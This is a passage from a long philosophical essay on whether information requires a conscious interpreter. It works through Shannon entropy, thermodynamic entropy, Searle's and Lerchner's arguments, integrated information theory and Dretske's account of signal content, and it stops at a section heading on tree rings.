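# Does information need someone to interpret it? Meaning, observers and the energy cost of information

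## What is in dispute: the senses of "information" and of "agent"

Some philosophers and scientists hold that a pattern becomes information only when a mind gives it meaning. Others hold that information exists in the physical world whether or not anyone interprets it, and some of them cite the physical result that erasing a stored bit releases a minimum amount of heat. The two sides disagree about whether physics alone fixes what a system encodes, and whether the heat depends on what the bits mean or on what an observer knows. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because engineers, physicists and philosophers use the word "information" for different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* records that Claude Shannon, the mathematician who devised the best-known measure of information, doubted that any single concept would cover all the uses.

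### The unread letter

Suppose a 1,000-bit computer memory holds a letter in a script that had 32 signs. Each sign takes five bits, so the letter is 200 signs long. Its author and everyone else who knew the language are dead, so nobody can read it.

A technician can still establish the memory's pattern. She measures the voltage on each cell, applies a rule about which voltages count as 0 and which as 1, and writes out a row of 1,000 digits. The amount of information is separate from the pattern. The memory has room for 1,000 bits, since 1,000 two-state cells have 2^1000 possible arrangements, but the amount of information in the engineers' sense also depends on how likely each arrangement was. The memory is also correlated with the keys the author pressed, with any duplicate of the letter and, if the author wrote truthfully about a flood, with the flood. Physical causes produced those correlations,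 and they remained after the last reader died. The technician cannot determine what the letter means by measuring the cells, including whether it is a love letter or an invoice.

People already regarded Egyptian hieroglyphs as information before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone, when no one could interpret them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that the stone changed only how accessible their meaning was. Mingers (2013), in *Prefiguring Floridi's Theory of Semantic Information*, reviews theories that make information relative to its receiver. On these theories, a message in an unknown language may yield no information, and a timetable contains none until somebody consults it. Mingers rejects them, arguing that a Chinese book contains information even for a person who can't read Chinese, just as a locked safe contains money even for a person who doesn't know the combination.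 This comparison assumes the point in dispute, which is whether information, like the money, is there even when a person can't get at it.

### Counting bits

Shannon's measure applies to a source, meaning anything that produces one of a set of possible messages with certain probabilities. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the source's entropy, its average uncertainty, as

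H = −Σ p log₂ p

One calculates Shannon entropy, in bits, by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding the results and reversing the sign. A fair coin gives 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives less, because its tosses are easier to predict. Heads counts for 0.15 bits and tails for 3.32, but tails turns up only one time in ten, so the average is about 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads gives 0 bits.

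Shannon showed that only this formula, up to a choice of unit, varies smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and gives the same result when one choice is split into two successive ones. He put little weight on this derivation. He thought the measure was really justified by what could be done with it, above all by a theorem that H is the smallest average number of binary digits per symbol needed to encode the source's output without loss. He estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, counting statistical patterns up to about eight letters long. If the lost language resembled English in this respect, a good code would compress letters of 200 signs into about 500 bits on average. So 1,000 bits is the capacity of the memory, and about 500 bits is the entropy of the source that filled it.

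Describing correlation requires two more quantities, conditional entropy and mutual information. Suppose a clerk writes down each toss of a fair coin but gets it wrong one time in ten. Someone who sees only the note "heads" should assign a 90% probability to the coin having landed heads, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. This is the conditional entropy of the coin given the note. Subtracting it from the coin's original 1 bit of uncertainty gives 0.53 bits, the mutual information between coin and note. It measures how much knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average, and is the same in both directions.

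Shannon gave the example of a channel that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second, of which one in a hundred arrives wrong. The channel transmits 919 bits of information a second, because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong and would need another 81 bits a second to find out. Simply subtracting the ten expected errors would give 990. The flaw in that method is clearest when noise makes the output independent of the input. Half the digits would still match by chance, so the method would give a rate of 500 bits a second, although the channel would transmit no information.

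The same arithmetic applies to the letter. If its bits behaved like 1,000 fair coin tosses, a duplicate with one bit in a hundred flipped at random would share 919 bits of information with the original. An archivist could estimate this from the error rate without reading the letter.

### Meaning set aside

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory. He granted that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to things or correlate with them, but called this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The designer of a telephone line does not know what callers will say, so the line must handle every message they might choose. Its design depends on the range of possible messages and their probabilities. Information measured this way, by probabilities and correlations alone, is called syntactic information. Semantic information concerns content or significance, and the rival positions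 define it differently.

The mathematician Warren Weaver wrote the best-known commentary on the theory. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, sorted the problems of communication into three levels:

- the technical problem of how accurately the symbols arrive
- the semantic problem of how precisely they convey the intended meaning
- the effectiveness problem of how far the meaning, once received, affects conduct in the desired way

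Shannon's theory addresses the technical problem. Weaver wrote that information in this theory concerns what one could say more than what one does say. If a sender is equally likely to send the whole King James Bible or the word "Yes", the choice amounts to one bit. A message full of meaning and a piece of nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information.

The levels are distinct, because a message can arrive and be understood without changing what its recipients do. In June 1944, for example, the BBC read out two lines of a poem by Verlaine as coded signals that the invasion of France was imminent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts each line at almost one bit, since each amounted to a "yes" that listeners half expected. German intelligence intercepted the lines, knew the code and notified Berlin, but the high command failed to alert its forces in Normandy.

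Weaver thought the levels were connected. Meaning can be conveyed only as accurately as the symbols are transmitted, so any limit on the channel also limits what people can convey. He suggested adding a "semantic receiver" to Shannon's diagram, a second stage of decoding that would fit the message to its audience, but he did not develop the idea. In the example of the letter, the ordinary receiver works perfectly, but the person who would act as the semantic receiver has died.

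### Entropy in physics

The other quantity called entropy is older and comes from the study of heat engines. Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Entropy*, stress that in its original form it neither involves probabilities nor measures disorder. Its definition uses a heat bath, a body so large that its temperature doesn't noticeably change when it takes in or gives up heat, like the air in a room around a cup of tea. When a body takes in heat by a process gentle enough to run equally well backwards, its thermodynamic entropy rises by the amount of heat divided by the absolute temperature. If 1,200 joules pass from a bath at 400 kelvin to a bath at 300 kelvin, the hot bath loses 3 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold one gains 4, so the total rises by 1 joule per kelvin.

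The second law of thermodynamics is that the total entropy of an isolated system cannot fall. Two nineteenth-century versions concern machines that work in cycles, returning each time to their starting state. In one version, no such machine can have as its only result the drawing of heat from a bath to raise a weight. In the other, no such machine can have as its only result the transfer of heat from a colder bath to a hotter one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* recounts that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell saw by 1867 that if heat is the motion of atoms, the law can hold only statistically, because chance will sometimes cause a small decrease in entropy.

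Probabilities enter with statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat by the motion of atoms. Here p is the probability that the atoms of a system are in a particular configuration, and the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs defined entropy as

S = −k Σ p ln p

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as the form that physicists now take to be the most general. Apart from the constant and the base of the logarithm, it is Shannon's formula. Given the same probabilities, one bit of Shannon entropy corresponds to k ln 2 of Gibbs entropy, or about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

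Shannon pointed out the likeness himself. By a much-repeated story, John von Neumann urged him to use the name "entropy" partly because nobody knows what entropy really is, so he would win every argument. But the probabilities in Shannon's formula are usually those of messages, while those in Gibbs's are usually those of arrangements of atoms. The chip that stores the letter has a thermodynamic entropy from the jostling of its atoms that is many orders of magnitude larger than the contribution of the 1,000 bits. Frigg and Werndl report that physicists can establish the link from Gibbs's formula back to heat and temperature only case by case, as they have for an ideal gas. Researchers also disagree about whether the likeness means anything. Lent's *Information and Entropy in Physical Systems* treats thermodynamic entropy as a special case of Shannon's, while Attard's *Information vs Thermodynamic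 Entropy* (2024) argues that they are different quantities and that the second law has no bearing on Shannon's.

### What "requires an agent" can mean

The claim that information requires an agent is ambiguous because both "agent" and "requires" can mean several things. In the narrowest sense, an agent is a conscious mind, something that has experiences. A broader sense includes anything intelligent, whether or not it is conscious. An even broader sense includes any system that keeps itself going, such as an amoeba or a sunflower, both of which respond usefully to their surroundings without understanding meaning. The broadest sense includes any physical memory, meaning any object that ends up in one of several states depending on the state of something else.

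Physicists have moved from one end of this range to the other within a single argument. Maxwell's demon is an imagined tiny being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so makes heat flow from cold to hot without any work being done. In 1914 Marian Smoluchowski argued that no automatic device could do this reliably, but he left open that one might if "intelligent beings" operated it. Leo Szilard replied in 1929 with an engine containing one molecule. Its operator must find out which half of a box the molecule is in, and Szilard argued that gaining this knowledge produces entropy, whatever the operator is like. In 1982 Charles Bennett used a small magnet as the operator's memory, whose polarity comes to match the molecule's position. Karl Popper had already devised a version with no operator, in which the molecule pushes a partition to one side and lifts whichever weight is attached.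 Defenders of Bennett's analysis answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on thermodynamic entropy, that the partition's final position is still a record of where the molecule was, which would mean that a partition can take the role Smoluchowski left open for an intelligent being.

"Requires" is equally ambiguous. An agent might be necessary for information to exist, to be measured, or to be read. Weststeijn (2022), in *The Relation Between Shannon Information and Semantic Information*, distinguishes the existence of information from its description. A source might have a certain quantity of information even if no mind uses it, but whether anyone can describe that quantity without referring to a mind is a separate question.

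Measurement is the harder case, because Shannon's formula needs probabilities and it may be unclear whose they are. Frigg and Werndl explain that if the source is a genuinely random process, the probabilities belong to the source and its entropy is an objective property, but if the source is not random, they express only what a receiver believes. The letter's author did not choose words at random. An archivist who knows the typical frequencies of the signs might put the uncertainty at 500 bits, one who knows nothing about the script at 1,000, and one who holds a perfect duplicate at 0, and all three would be using the formula correctly. This doesn't show that the letter's pattern depends on the archivists, only that a figure in bits is incomplete until somebody says which probabilities went into it.

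People agree that reading requires a reader but disagree about what can count as one. Shannon allowed the destination of a message to be a "person (or thing)". Mingers holds that information exists without an observer, but that only a sentient being can turn it into meaning. He therefore gives opposite answers to whether information needs an observer and whether meaning does, which the slogan combines into one question.

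The main positions in the dispute are these:

- Information exists only for a conscious mind, so the memory holds nothing but voltages until someone takes them as signs.
- Information is in the world whether or not anyone reads it, and the loss of the script's last reader took away access to the letter's information without destroying it.
- Meaning needs a user, but the user need not be intelligent, since a correlation can matter to any system that depends on it to keep going.
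- Information is physical, because resetting a memory whose contents are random has a minimum cost in heat that no design can avoid.
- The heat is real but is not a cost of information, since it comes from the physical steps needed to control matter at the scale of molecules.

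## The view that information exists only for a conscious mind

John Searle, an American philosopher of mind, gave this view its best-known form. He called features of the world observer-independent if they exist whatever anyone thinks about them, and observer-relative if they exist only because people treat things in a certain way. The blog post *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* quotes a 2013 book review in which he gave mountains and tectonic plates as examples of observer-independent things, and marriage, property and money as examples of observer-relative ones. A banknote is money only because people accept it as payment, so if people disappeared, it would be just paper and ink.

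Observer-relative things are still real, and individuals can be wrong about them. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged banknote has made a mistake even if he never finds out. In Searle's scheme, consciousness is subjective but observer-independent. A toothache exists only while somebody feels it, but it doesn't depend on anyone else regarding it as a toothache.

Searle held that information always depends on consciousness. In The New York Review of Books in 2013, he wrote that either a conscious experience carries the information, like his own thought that Obama was president, or "a conscious agent attributes information to some nonconscious system", as he did with his computer. In a 2014 exchange in the same magazine, he called the information in books, computers and temperature gauges derivative, and wrote that "all information is dependent on conscious minds". He argued that the mercury in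 a thermometer knows nothing about temperature. It expands and contracts, and people use its height to find out how warm the room is.

On this view, the information in the dead-language letter began in its author's conscious thoughts. The computer memory held derivative information as long as people could interpret its voltages as signs. Even the technician's row of digits is observer-relative, because the voltages count as 0s and 1s only under the rule she applied.

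Searle used the division against a common kind of explanation in psychology and neuroscience. Proust sets out the argument in a review of Searle's book *Consciousness and Language*. A causal explanation has to cite real features of the world. Researchers who explain behavior by the information a brain processes unconsciously are citing something observer-relative, and Searle thought that an observer could describe any system of any complexity as processing information. Such a description therefore can't identify what causes the behavior. In his example, a hungry dog doesn't need symbols or sentences to want food, because it simply feels hungry.

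Proust objects that Searle gets this result from his definition, which says information is present only if a thinker can read it off. Explaining beliefs by information would then be circular, since it takes beliefs to extract the information. But Searle admits another sense of the word, in which tree rings contain information about a tree's age because the number of rings matches the number of years. Proust points out that cognitive scientists rely on this sense. She adds that people learn a great deal without being conscious of it. If this unconscious learning controls what they do, information can have effects whether or not anyone attributes it to them.

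Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher whose book Searle had reviewed, objected to the division itself in the 2014 exchange. He used food as an example. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, so food isn't independent of eaters, but it isn't a matter of opinion either, since sand is never food. Floridi argued that semantic information, such as a train timetable, also depends on the right kind of message and the right kind of receiver. Searle did not address the example in his reply. He repeated that information is either conscious or derivative, and attacked Floridi's broader statement that "what is real is informational". The food example is a problem for him because plants and bacteria also need food. If information is relational in the same way, it needs a receiver, but Searle would need a further argument to show that the receiver must be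 conscious.

### If every mind vanished

The science journalist John Horgan reached the same conclusion in Scientific American's *Why information can't be the basis of reality*. He was arguing against the physicist John Wheeler, whose slogan "it from bit" meant that every particle and field ultimately owes its existence to the answers to yes-or-no questions. Horgan accepted that all information has some physical form but denied that everything physical is information. He wrote that the concept of information makes no sense without something to be informed, which he took to be a conscious observer capable of choice. If all humans vanished tomorrow, he argued, the information would vanish with them, and books and computers would be "as dumb as stumps and stones".

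Horgan's claim is coherent, though it may seem absurd that a library could lose all its information if people vanished, and regain it if visitors from elsewhere learned to read the books, while every page stayed the same. Banknotes would also stop being money if people vanished, and could become money again without any change in the paper.

However, the thought experiment doesn't show that information is more like the money than the paper. If correlations count as information, a printed tide table would still contain information the day after people vanished, because it would still match the tides. Horgan also moves from "something to be informed" to "a conscious observer" without an argument. A thermostat switches off a boiler when the room is warm enough, and he would have to deny that anything has informed the thermostat. His essay gives no reason to deny this beyond the appeal to common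 sense.

Wilkins (2011), in *Descartes before the horse*, rejected that appeal to common sense, because many true things offend it, but agreed with Horgan's conclusion. He argued from the difference between a sign and what it signifies. A perfect description of a man typing on his computer is not the typing. He thinks physicists who conclude that the universe consists of information, because they can describe it with equations, have confused the description with the thing. For him, information is an abstraction that exists, if it exists at all, only in how people use signs. This is a good objection to "it from bit", but it is weaker against the claim that information consists of correlations, because a tide table and the tide, though different things, can match without anyone there to describe the match.

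### Lerchner's argument from the alphabet

A more detailed argument appeared in March 2026. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, tries to show why physics alone could never supply information. Its author works at Google DeepMind, though the paper carries a disclaimer, as PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes, that its conclusions are not his employer's. The argument runs as follows:

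1. To process information in the strict sense, a system needs a finite alphabet of discrete symbols and a probability distribution over them.
2. At the scale of organisms and machines, physical quantities such as voltage, light intensity and chemical concentration vary continuously. They may settle into stable states, as when a transistor holds at 5 volts. Lerchner calls this "discretization".
3. A stable state is not yet a symbol. Somebody has to treat a whole range of slightly different physical states as one interchangeable token and assign it to a fixed set, such as {0, 1}. Lerchner calls this "alphabetization", and holds that physics never does it.
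4. Only an agent with concepts can assign symbols, and an agent gets concepts by extracting what its experiences have in common, as it gets the concept of red from many experiences of red. Lerchner calls this agent the "mapmaker", because he thinks "observer" suggests someone who passively looks at a map that already exists.
5. Information therefore presupposes a cognitive agent that has experiences. It is a derivative property and not a basic constituent of the universe.

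Lerchner gives the example of a voltage that rises from 2.0 to 2.1 volts. The rise is a real event in the circuit, with causes and effects, but nothing has happened in the computation, because the mapmaker has counted both voltages as the same symbol. Lerchner argues that people who think the symbols were in the circuit from the start have projected the scientist's alphabet back onto the physical system.

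He concludes that no program can produce consciousness, because computation already requires a conscious mapmaker. An artificial system might still be conscious, but only because of what it is made of and how that matter behaves.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, support the argument but show that most of it is older. They trace it to Searle and to Alfred Korzybski, who wrote in 1933 that the map is not the territory. Lerchner claims that his method is new. Searle's thought experiment, in which a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and gives correct answers without understanding them, relies on the reader's intuition that something is missing. Lerchner tries to do without that intuition by asking where the symbols come from.

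### Whether information needs an alphabet

Shannon's theory does not in fact require a finite alphabet. His 1948 paper covers continuous signals as well as discrete ones, and mutual information has a definition for quantities that vary smoothly:

I = ∬ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] dx dy

Here p(x, y) is the probability density for a pair of values, and p(x) and p(y) are the densities for each quantity alone. The fraction shows how often two values occur together relative to how often they would if the quantities were unrelated. If the quantities are unrelated, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the mutual information are both 0.

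Suppose the temperature of a room follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and Searle's thermometer adds an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The formula then reduces to ½ log₂(1 + 9), where 9 is the variance of the temperature divided by the variance of the error. The height of the mercury and the temperature of the room therefore share about 1.66 bits. This calculation does not divide either quantity into symbols, and the result is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

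Lerchner's premise is closer to the truth about entropy than about mutual information. The entropy of the room's temperature is about 3.6 bits if one records it in whole degrees and about 7.0 bits in tenths of a degree, and it grows without limit as the steps get finer. So the entropy of a continuous quantity does depend on how someone divides it up. But the mutual information between the room's temperature and the mercury approaches 1.66 bits as the steps get finer, so the amount that the mercury reveals about the room doesn't depend on anyone's choice of alphabet. It does depend on a probability distribution, as Lerchner says, but that distribution can describe how often the room is warm, which is a fact about the weather and the heating.

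Lerchner also applies his claim to continuous devices. The hands of an analog clock sweep through every angle, and he argues that the clock contains no time until somebody maps an angle onto "3:00 PM". He says the same of a future computer chip that worked with continuous charges, because identifying a charge as a "readout" would already alphabetize it. In these cases, however, the mapmaker supplies a meaning, and the argument no longer relies on a finite alphabet. The angle of the hour hand still correlates with the position of the sun when nobody is in the room. The clock argument may therefore show that semantic information needs a mind, but it doesn't show that syntactic information does.

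One can also question the claim that physics never supplies an alphabet. Atoms have discrete energy levels, and the genetic code looks like an alphabet that no mind assigned. Lerchner answers the quantum point in a footnote, writing that even if nature is discrete at the smallest scale, the gradients that organisms live on are continuous, and a mapmaker still has to translate quantum states into the classical symbols that computers use. This reply concerns computers and does not show that discrete quantum states cannot serve as an alphabet in Shannon's formula, which needs only distinct outcomes and their probabilities.

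In the example of 2.0 and 2.1 volts, the next transistor in the circuit responds to both voltages in the same way if both lie above its threshold. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, grant that engineers specify the threshold and that calling a voltage "1" is a convention. But they argue that once the device exists, its construction determines whether a given voltage opens a gate or changes a stored state, regardless of the label. The circuit therefore does some of the grouping that Lerchner credits to the mapmaker.

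Ma and Kanai conclude that Lerchner has shown only that symbols assigned from outside depend on an observer. To show that all computation does, he also needs the premise that computation consists only of such symbols. Bishop and Nasuto argue that the physical facts about the circuit don't determine which states to count or where the system ends, so somebody still has to choose. Ma and Kanai accept that any scientific description involves such choices, including a description of the heart, but nobody concludes that the person describing a heart creates it.

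### Who interprets the interpreter

A reader understands a letter with her brain, and its states are physical patterns too. If a physical pattern holds information only when someone interprets it, someone must interpret her brain states. That interpreter's states would need an interpreter as well, and so on without end, and nobody could ever finish reading a letter.

Searle avoids this regress by exempting conscious thought from the need for an interpreter. In a paper on Searle's argument about computation, Preston explains that Searle treats the meaning of a mental state as intrinsic to it, but treats syntax, the arrangement of symbols, as always observer-relative. On this view, Searle's thought that Obama was president is about Obama whether or not anyone interprets it. The position is coherent because symbols can get their meaning from thoughts that don't get theirs from anything else.

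With this exemption, the claim is no longer that every pattern needs an interpreter, because some patterns in brains have content of their own. Searle then has to explain what gives those patterns their content. He answered that consciousness is a biological phenomenon produced by the brain, and left it to scientists to discover which processes produce it. Until they do, it is hard to rule out that some unconscious process also has content of its own. Proust's cases of unconscious learning are candidates, since what people learn this way guides their behavior much as conscious beliefs do.

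Lerchner responds to the regress differently, by identifying the mapmaker with the whole living organism rather than a decoder inside the brain. He writes that the organism's metabolism directly filters a continuous environment into discrete states, without the organism choosing how to divide up its surroundings, so there is "no ghost reading the alphabet".

This stops the regress, but it seems to concede that dividing a continuous world into discrete states requires no interpretation. A bacterium's metabolism also makes it respond to some chemical concentrations and not to others. If bacteria have experiences, mapmakers are far more common than the phrase "cognitive agent" suggests. If they do not, metabolism can make the division without experience, and the step from alphabets to experiencing agents fails. Lerchner could reply that a bacterium only discretizes, and that experience turns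 a stable state into a symbol with a meaning. He would then need another account of what experience contributes, because discretization would not require it.

His answer to a different objection shows how he might explain it. Clustering algorithms sort unlabeled data into groups, which looks like forming concepts without any experience. Lerchner calls the center of such a group merely "a compressed address" in a mathematical space, and says it could become the concept of red only for an agent that had experienced red. The philosopher Alex Bogdan objects that Lerchner is assuming that having a concept requires consciousness, which "risks deciding the issue by definition". *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Bogdan's criticism with approval and adds that Lerchner describes forming abstractions as a physical process that uses energy.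 If so, the post argues, the mapmaker is part of the brain's activity, and Lerchner has to show why no other physical system could perform the same process by computing.

Lerchner would say that this objection confuses a process with a description of it. A computer that simulates photosynthesis, for example, produces no glucose. He makes the same reply to people who expect consciousness to emerge from a sufficiently complex program, as wetness emerges from water molecules. He argues that wetness comes from the physical behavior of the molecules, whereas a program is a description, and making a description more complex does not turn it into what it describes. The LessWrong post answers that thinking is a form of information processing, so simulating it, unlike simulating photosynthesis, may produce the real thing. The glucose analogy can't settle this dispute, because each side assumes its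 own answer to whether thinking is information processing.

The robot is a more useful case for the question about information. Suppose an engineer connects a program to cameras and mechanical arms, so its internal states track objects in the room. Lerchner grants that this solves part of the problem of meaning, because the symbols now refer to things outside the machine, but he denies that they mean anything to the machine. The cameras turn light into voltages, a converter calibrated by people turns the voltages into numbers, and the program handles only the numbers, just as a weather model connected to live sensors is still not weather. But if a robot's states can refer to a cup without the robot experiencing anything, the robot lacks experienced meaning rather than reference. Lerchner can still point to the people who calibrated the converter, but their role is to build the machine, and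 its states can keep tracking the cup after those people have left or died.

### The photodiode and "intrinsic" information

The regress would not arise if a system could have information for itself, with no interpreter inside or outside it. In 2013 the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch told Searle that they had a theory of such information. Tononi had developed integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a quantity called integrated information, and Koch had defended it in his book *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist*.

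A simplified example shows what the quantity measures. Two switches, A and B, each copy the other's position once a second. Their present positions together determine both earlier positions, which singles out one of four possible earlier states and amounts to 2 bits. But A's present position alone gives no information about A's earlier position, because A has just copied B, and the same is true of B. The parts contribute 0 bits and the whole has 2, so all of the information is integrated. If each switch stayed where it was instead, the pair would still determine its earlier state, but each switch would account for 1 bit and none of the information would be integrated.

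The probabilities in this calculation come from supposing that someone sets the switches to each of the four states equally often. They don't represent what an observer expects. The result depends on how the switches affect each other, not on what their positions stand for.

In his January 2013 review of Koch's book in the New York Review, Searle objected that information can't explain consciousness, because the information in question exists only relative to someone who is already conscious. One example was a photodiode, a light-sensitive component that the theory treats as having two states, light and dark. Searle compared it with his mercury thermometer, since people can use either device to learn something even though neither device knows anything.

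Koch and Tononi replied in a letter that their theory started from the same premise as Searle's, that consciousness exists and doesn't depend on an observer. They said they had introduced a notion of information that differs from Shannon's and measures "differences that make a difference" to a system from its intrinsic perspective. They did not defend Shannon information against the charge that it depends on an observer. Searle had also accused them of panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious. They answered that only local maxima of integrated information are conscious. On their view, each person in the United States is conscious, but the country as a whole is not.

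Searle replied by quoting Tononi's and Koch's own writings against them. In 2008 Tononi had written that a photodiode has "exactly 1 bit of consciousness". Searle found this absurd, and pointed out that if the theory really began by separating intrinsic from observer-relative information, the information in a photodiode should count as observer-relative. He argued that restricting the theory to integrated information did not help. Koch had attributed integrated information to personal computers, smartphones and even protons, which consist of three quarks, and Searle held that in all of them "the information is all in the eye of the beholder". He also noted that Koch had described the theory in his book as an elaborate version of panpsychism.

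The quotations support Searle on panpsychism. A theory in which protons are slightly conscious, but countries and other collections are not, is at least close to the view he attributed to it. His case about information is weaker. He asserted that integrated information is as observer-relative as the information in a thermometer, but he did not say which part of the calculation needs an observer. The best candidate is the choice of parts and states, since one could describe a phone in terms of atoms, transistors or whole chips. The theory's answer, which Ma and Kanai cite as an example of a measure that comes from a system's own dynamics, is to select the level of description at which the system's causal structure is greatest. Searle did not address this rule in his reply.

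The three men were due to continue the argument at a conference on consciousness that July. According to *Journal Club* (2013), a blog post for people attending the meeting, Searle had to cancel and the psychologist Gary Marcus took his place. Other readers divided along similar lines. *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs*, a response to the original review, objected that one can work out the information content of a physical system without anyone there to give it a meaning. McGinn (2014), a philosopher writing about Searle's later review of Floridi, disagreed and blamed much contemporary talk of information on a confusion between intrinsic and "projected" information. Koch and Tononi could accept that distinction, but they disagree with Searle about which systems have intrinsic information.

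The two sides' views of the brain were also closer than their letters suggest. Searle wrote in 1980 that a machine could think if it had internal causal powers equivalent to those of a brain, but he denied that running a program was enough. Integrated information theory can be read as a proposal about what those causal powers are.

Searle ended his rejoinder with what he called his deepest objection. He asked why a system should feel anything, even if Koch and Tononi could define information so that the system's "brute physics" determined whether it had any and what information it had. This is a serious difficulty for a theory of consciousness, but it does not show that such a definition is impossible. If one succeeded, there would be information that did not depend on a conscious mind, even if the photodiode felt nothing.

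## The view that information is in the world whether or not anyone reads it

In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the American philosopher Fred Dretske made the most detailed case that information doesn't need a mind. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) complained that cognitive scientists often treat information as something conscious agents impose on meaningless events, which he thought "puts things exactly backward". He wanted to explain why people can interpret things and television sets can't, and a theory that begins with interpreters assumes the ability it should explain. On his view, information existed before minds did, and minds developed out of it.

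### What a signal carries

Shannon's quantities are averages over everything a source might send, so they don't reveal what any one message is about. As Dretske put it, there is no meaningful average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He kept Shannon's conditional probabilities and used them to define the content of a single signal:

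A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone.

Here s is an object, F is a property it might have, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge's reading carries the information that there is gas in the tank if the tank could not be empty while the gauge shows that reading. The condition involving only k excludes what the receiver already knows, so the reading doesn't carry this information to a driver who has just filled the tank and knows there is gas in it.

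The probability has to come from a lawful connection, not from coincidence. Two rooms may both be at 72 degrees, but a thermometer in one carries no information about the other, because it would read the same if the other room were freezing. Dretske, in *The Metaphysics of Information*, gave the related example of a stopped clock, which shows the right time twice a day although nobody can learn the time from it. He also held that information is always true, arguing that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

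A signal can carry information in this sense even if nobody understands it. When litmus paper changes color in an acid, it carries the information that the liquid is an acid, even if the only person watching knows no chemistry. The memory that holds the dead-language letter carries the information that its author pressed certain keys, if nothing else could have produced those voltages. It carries the information that there was a flood only if the author would not have written those words without one.

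### The peanut and the four shells

Dretske's book illustrates the role of k, what the receiver already knows, with a guessing game. A peanut is under one of four shells. A man turns over shells 1 and 2 and finds nothing. A woman who doesn't know his results then joins him, and they turn over shell 3, which is also empty. The man has learned that the peanut is under shell 4, but the woman has learned only that it isn't under shell 3.

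For the man, the probability that the peanut is under shell 4 has risen from 1/2 to 1, so the empty shell carried that information to him. For the woman, it has risen only from 1/4 to 1/3, which is not enough for the shell to have carried that information to her. In Shannon's units, the discovery gave him 1 bit and gave her log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits.

Dretske's definition of information seems to depend on a mind, which he wanted to leave out. Jaeger (2004) describes the definition as holding "relative to a given subject". Dretske's account of knowledge may also be circular, because he defines knowledge as belief caused by information. If information depends on what somebody already knows, he has used knowledge to explain knowledge.

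Dretske answered that we can eliminate k by applying the definition repeatedly. The man knew from earlier signals that shells 1 and 2 were empty. We can ask what information those signals carried, and continue back to signals whose information depends on no earlier knowledge. Scarantino writes in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that, to his knowledge, nobody has spelled this answer out in detail. A post on the philosophy blog The Informational Turn offers a simpler answer, which treats the successive discoveries as a single signal spread over time. If there is one peanut under four shells and three are empty, the peanut is under the remaining shell, regardless of who has been watching.

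The blog's answer is more convincing because it replaces facts about the man with facts about the shells. Scarantino makes a similar change by replacing k with "background data", a set of propositions that need not be known to anyone. We explain what an actual animal or person does using the data available to that individual, but the definition doesn't require this. The relation between the empty shells and the peanut therefore doesn't depend on what people know, although what they can learn from an empty shell does.

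Dretske also gave a version without k, in which a law must guarantee that s is F whenever the signal occurs. This avoids the circle but can't account for the shell example. If the peanut had not been under shell 4, it might have been under shell 1, and shell 3 would still have been empty. So by this standard, the empty shell 3 gives neither of them the information that the peanut is under shell 4.

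### Unreliable signals

Few real signals make anything certain. One digit in a hundred was wrong in the archivist's duplicate of the letter, so a 1 in the duplicate makes it 99% likely that the original had a 1 there. Dretske's definition requires certainty, so the duplicate doesn't carry the information that any particular digit was a 1, although the two copies share 919 bits by Shannon's measure.

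Dretske had three reasons for insisting on certainty. If 90% were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red and the information that it is heavy without carrying the information that it is both, since two claims that are each 91% likely may be less than 90% likely to be true together. He also thought that a perfect copy of a copy must carry whatever the original carried, which he called the xerox principle. With a lower threshold, every link in a chain could meet the threshold while the chain as a whole fell short. Finally, he tied information to knowledge, and someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red.

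The philosopher of science Patrick Suppes thought this standard belonged to an idealized world. In *Probability and information*, he pointed out that Geiger counters miss some particles and give false alarms, and that physicists have reported the margins of error of their measurements since the nineteenth century. He thought it would be absurd to conclude that their experiments convey no information. He also accepted that information decays with copying, as people expect it to. If someone copied the archivist's duplicate with the same error rate, the new copy would share about 860 bits with the original, and a tenth-generation copy about 560.

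Scarantino drops the requirement of certainty. On his theory, a signal carries information about a state of affairs whenever it changes the probability of that state, relative to the background data. The amount is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. A 1 in the duplicate raises the probability of a 1 in the original from 50% to 99%, which gives 0.99 bits, and lowers the probability of a 0 from 50% to 1%, which gives −5.64 bits. Weighting these figures by 99% and 1% gives an average of 0.919 bits per digit, the same as Shannon's.

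This change removes Dretske's guarantee that information is true and sufficient for knowledge. But it makes the claim that information exists without readers easier to defend, because imperfect correlations are common in nature and, like perfect ones, don't depend on readers.

### Tree rings

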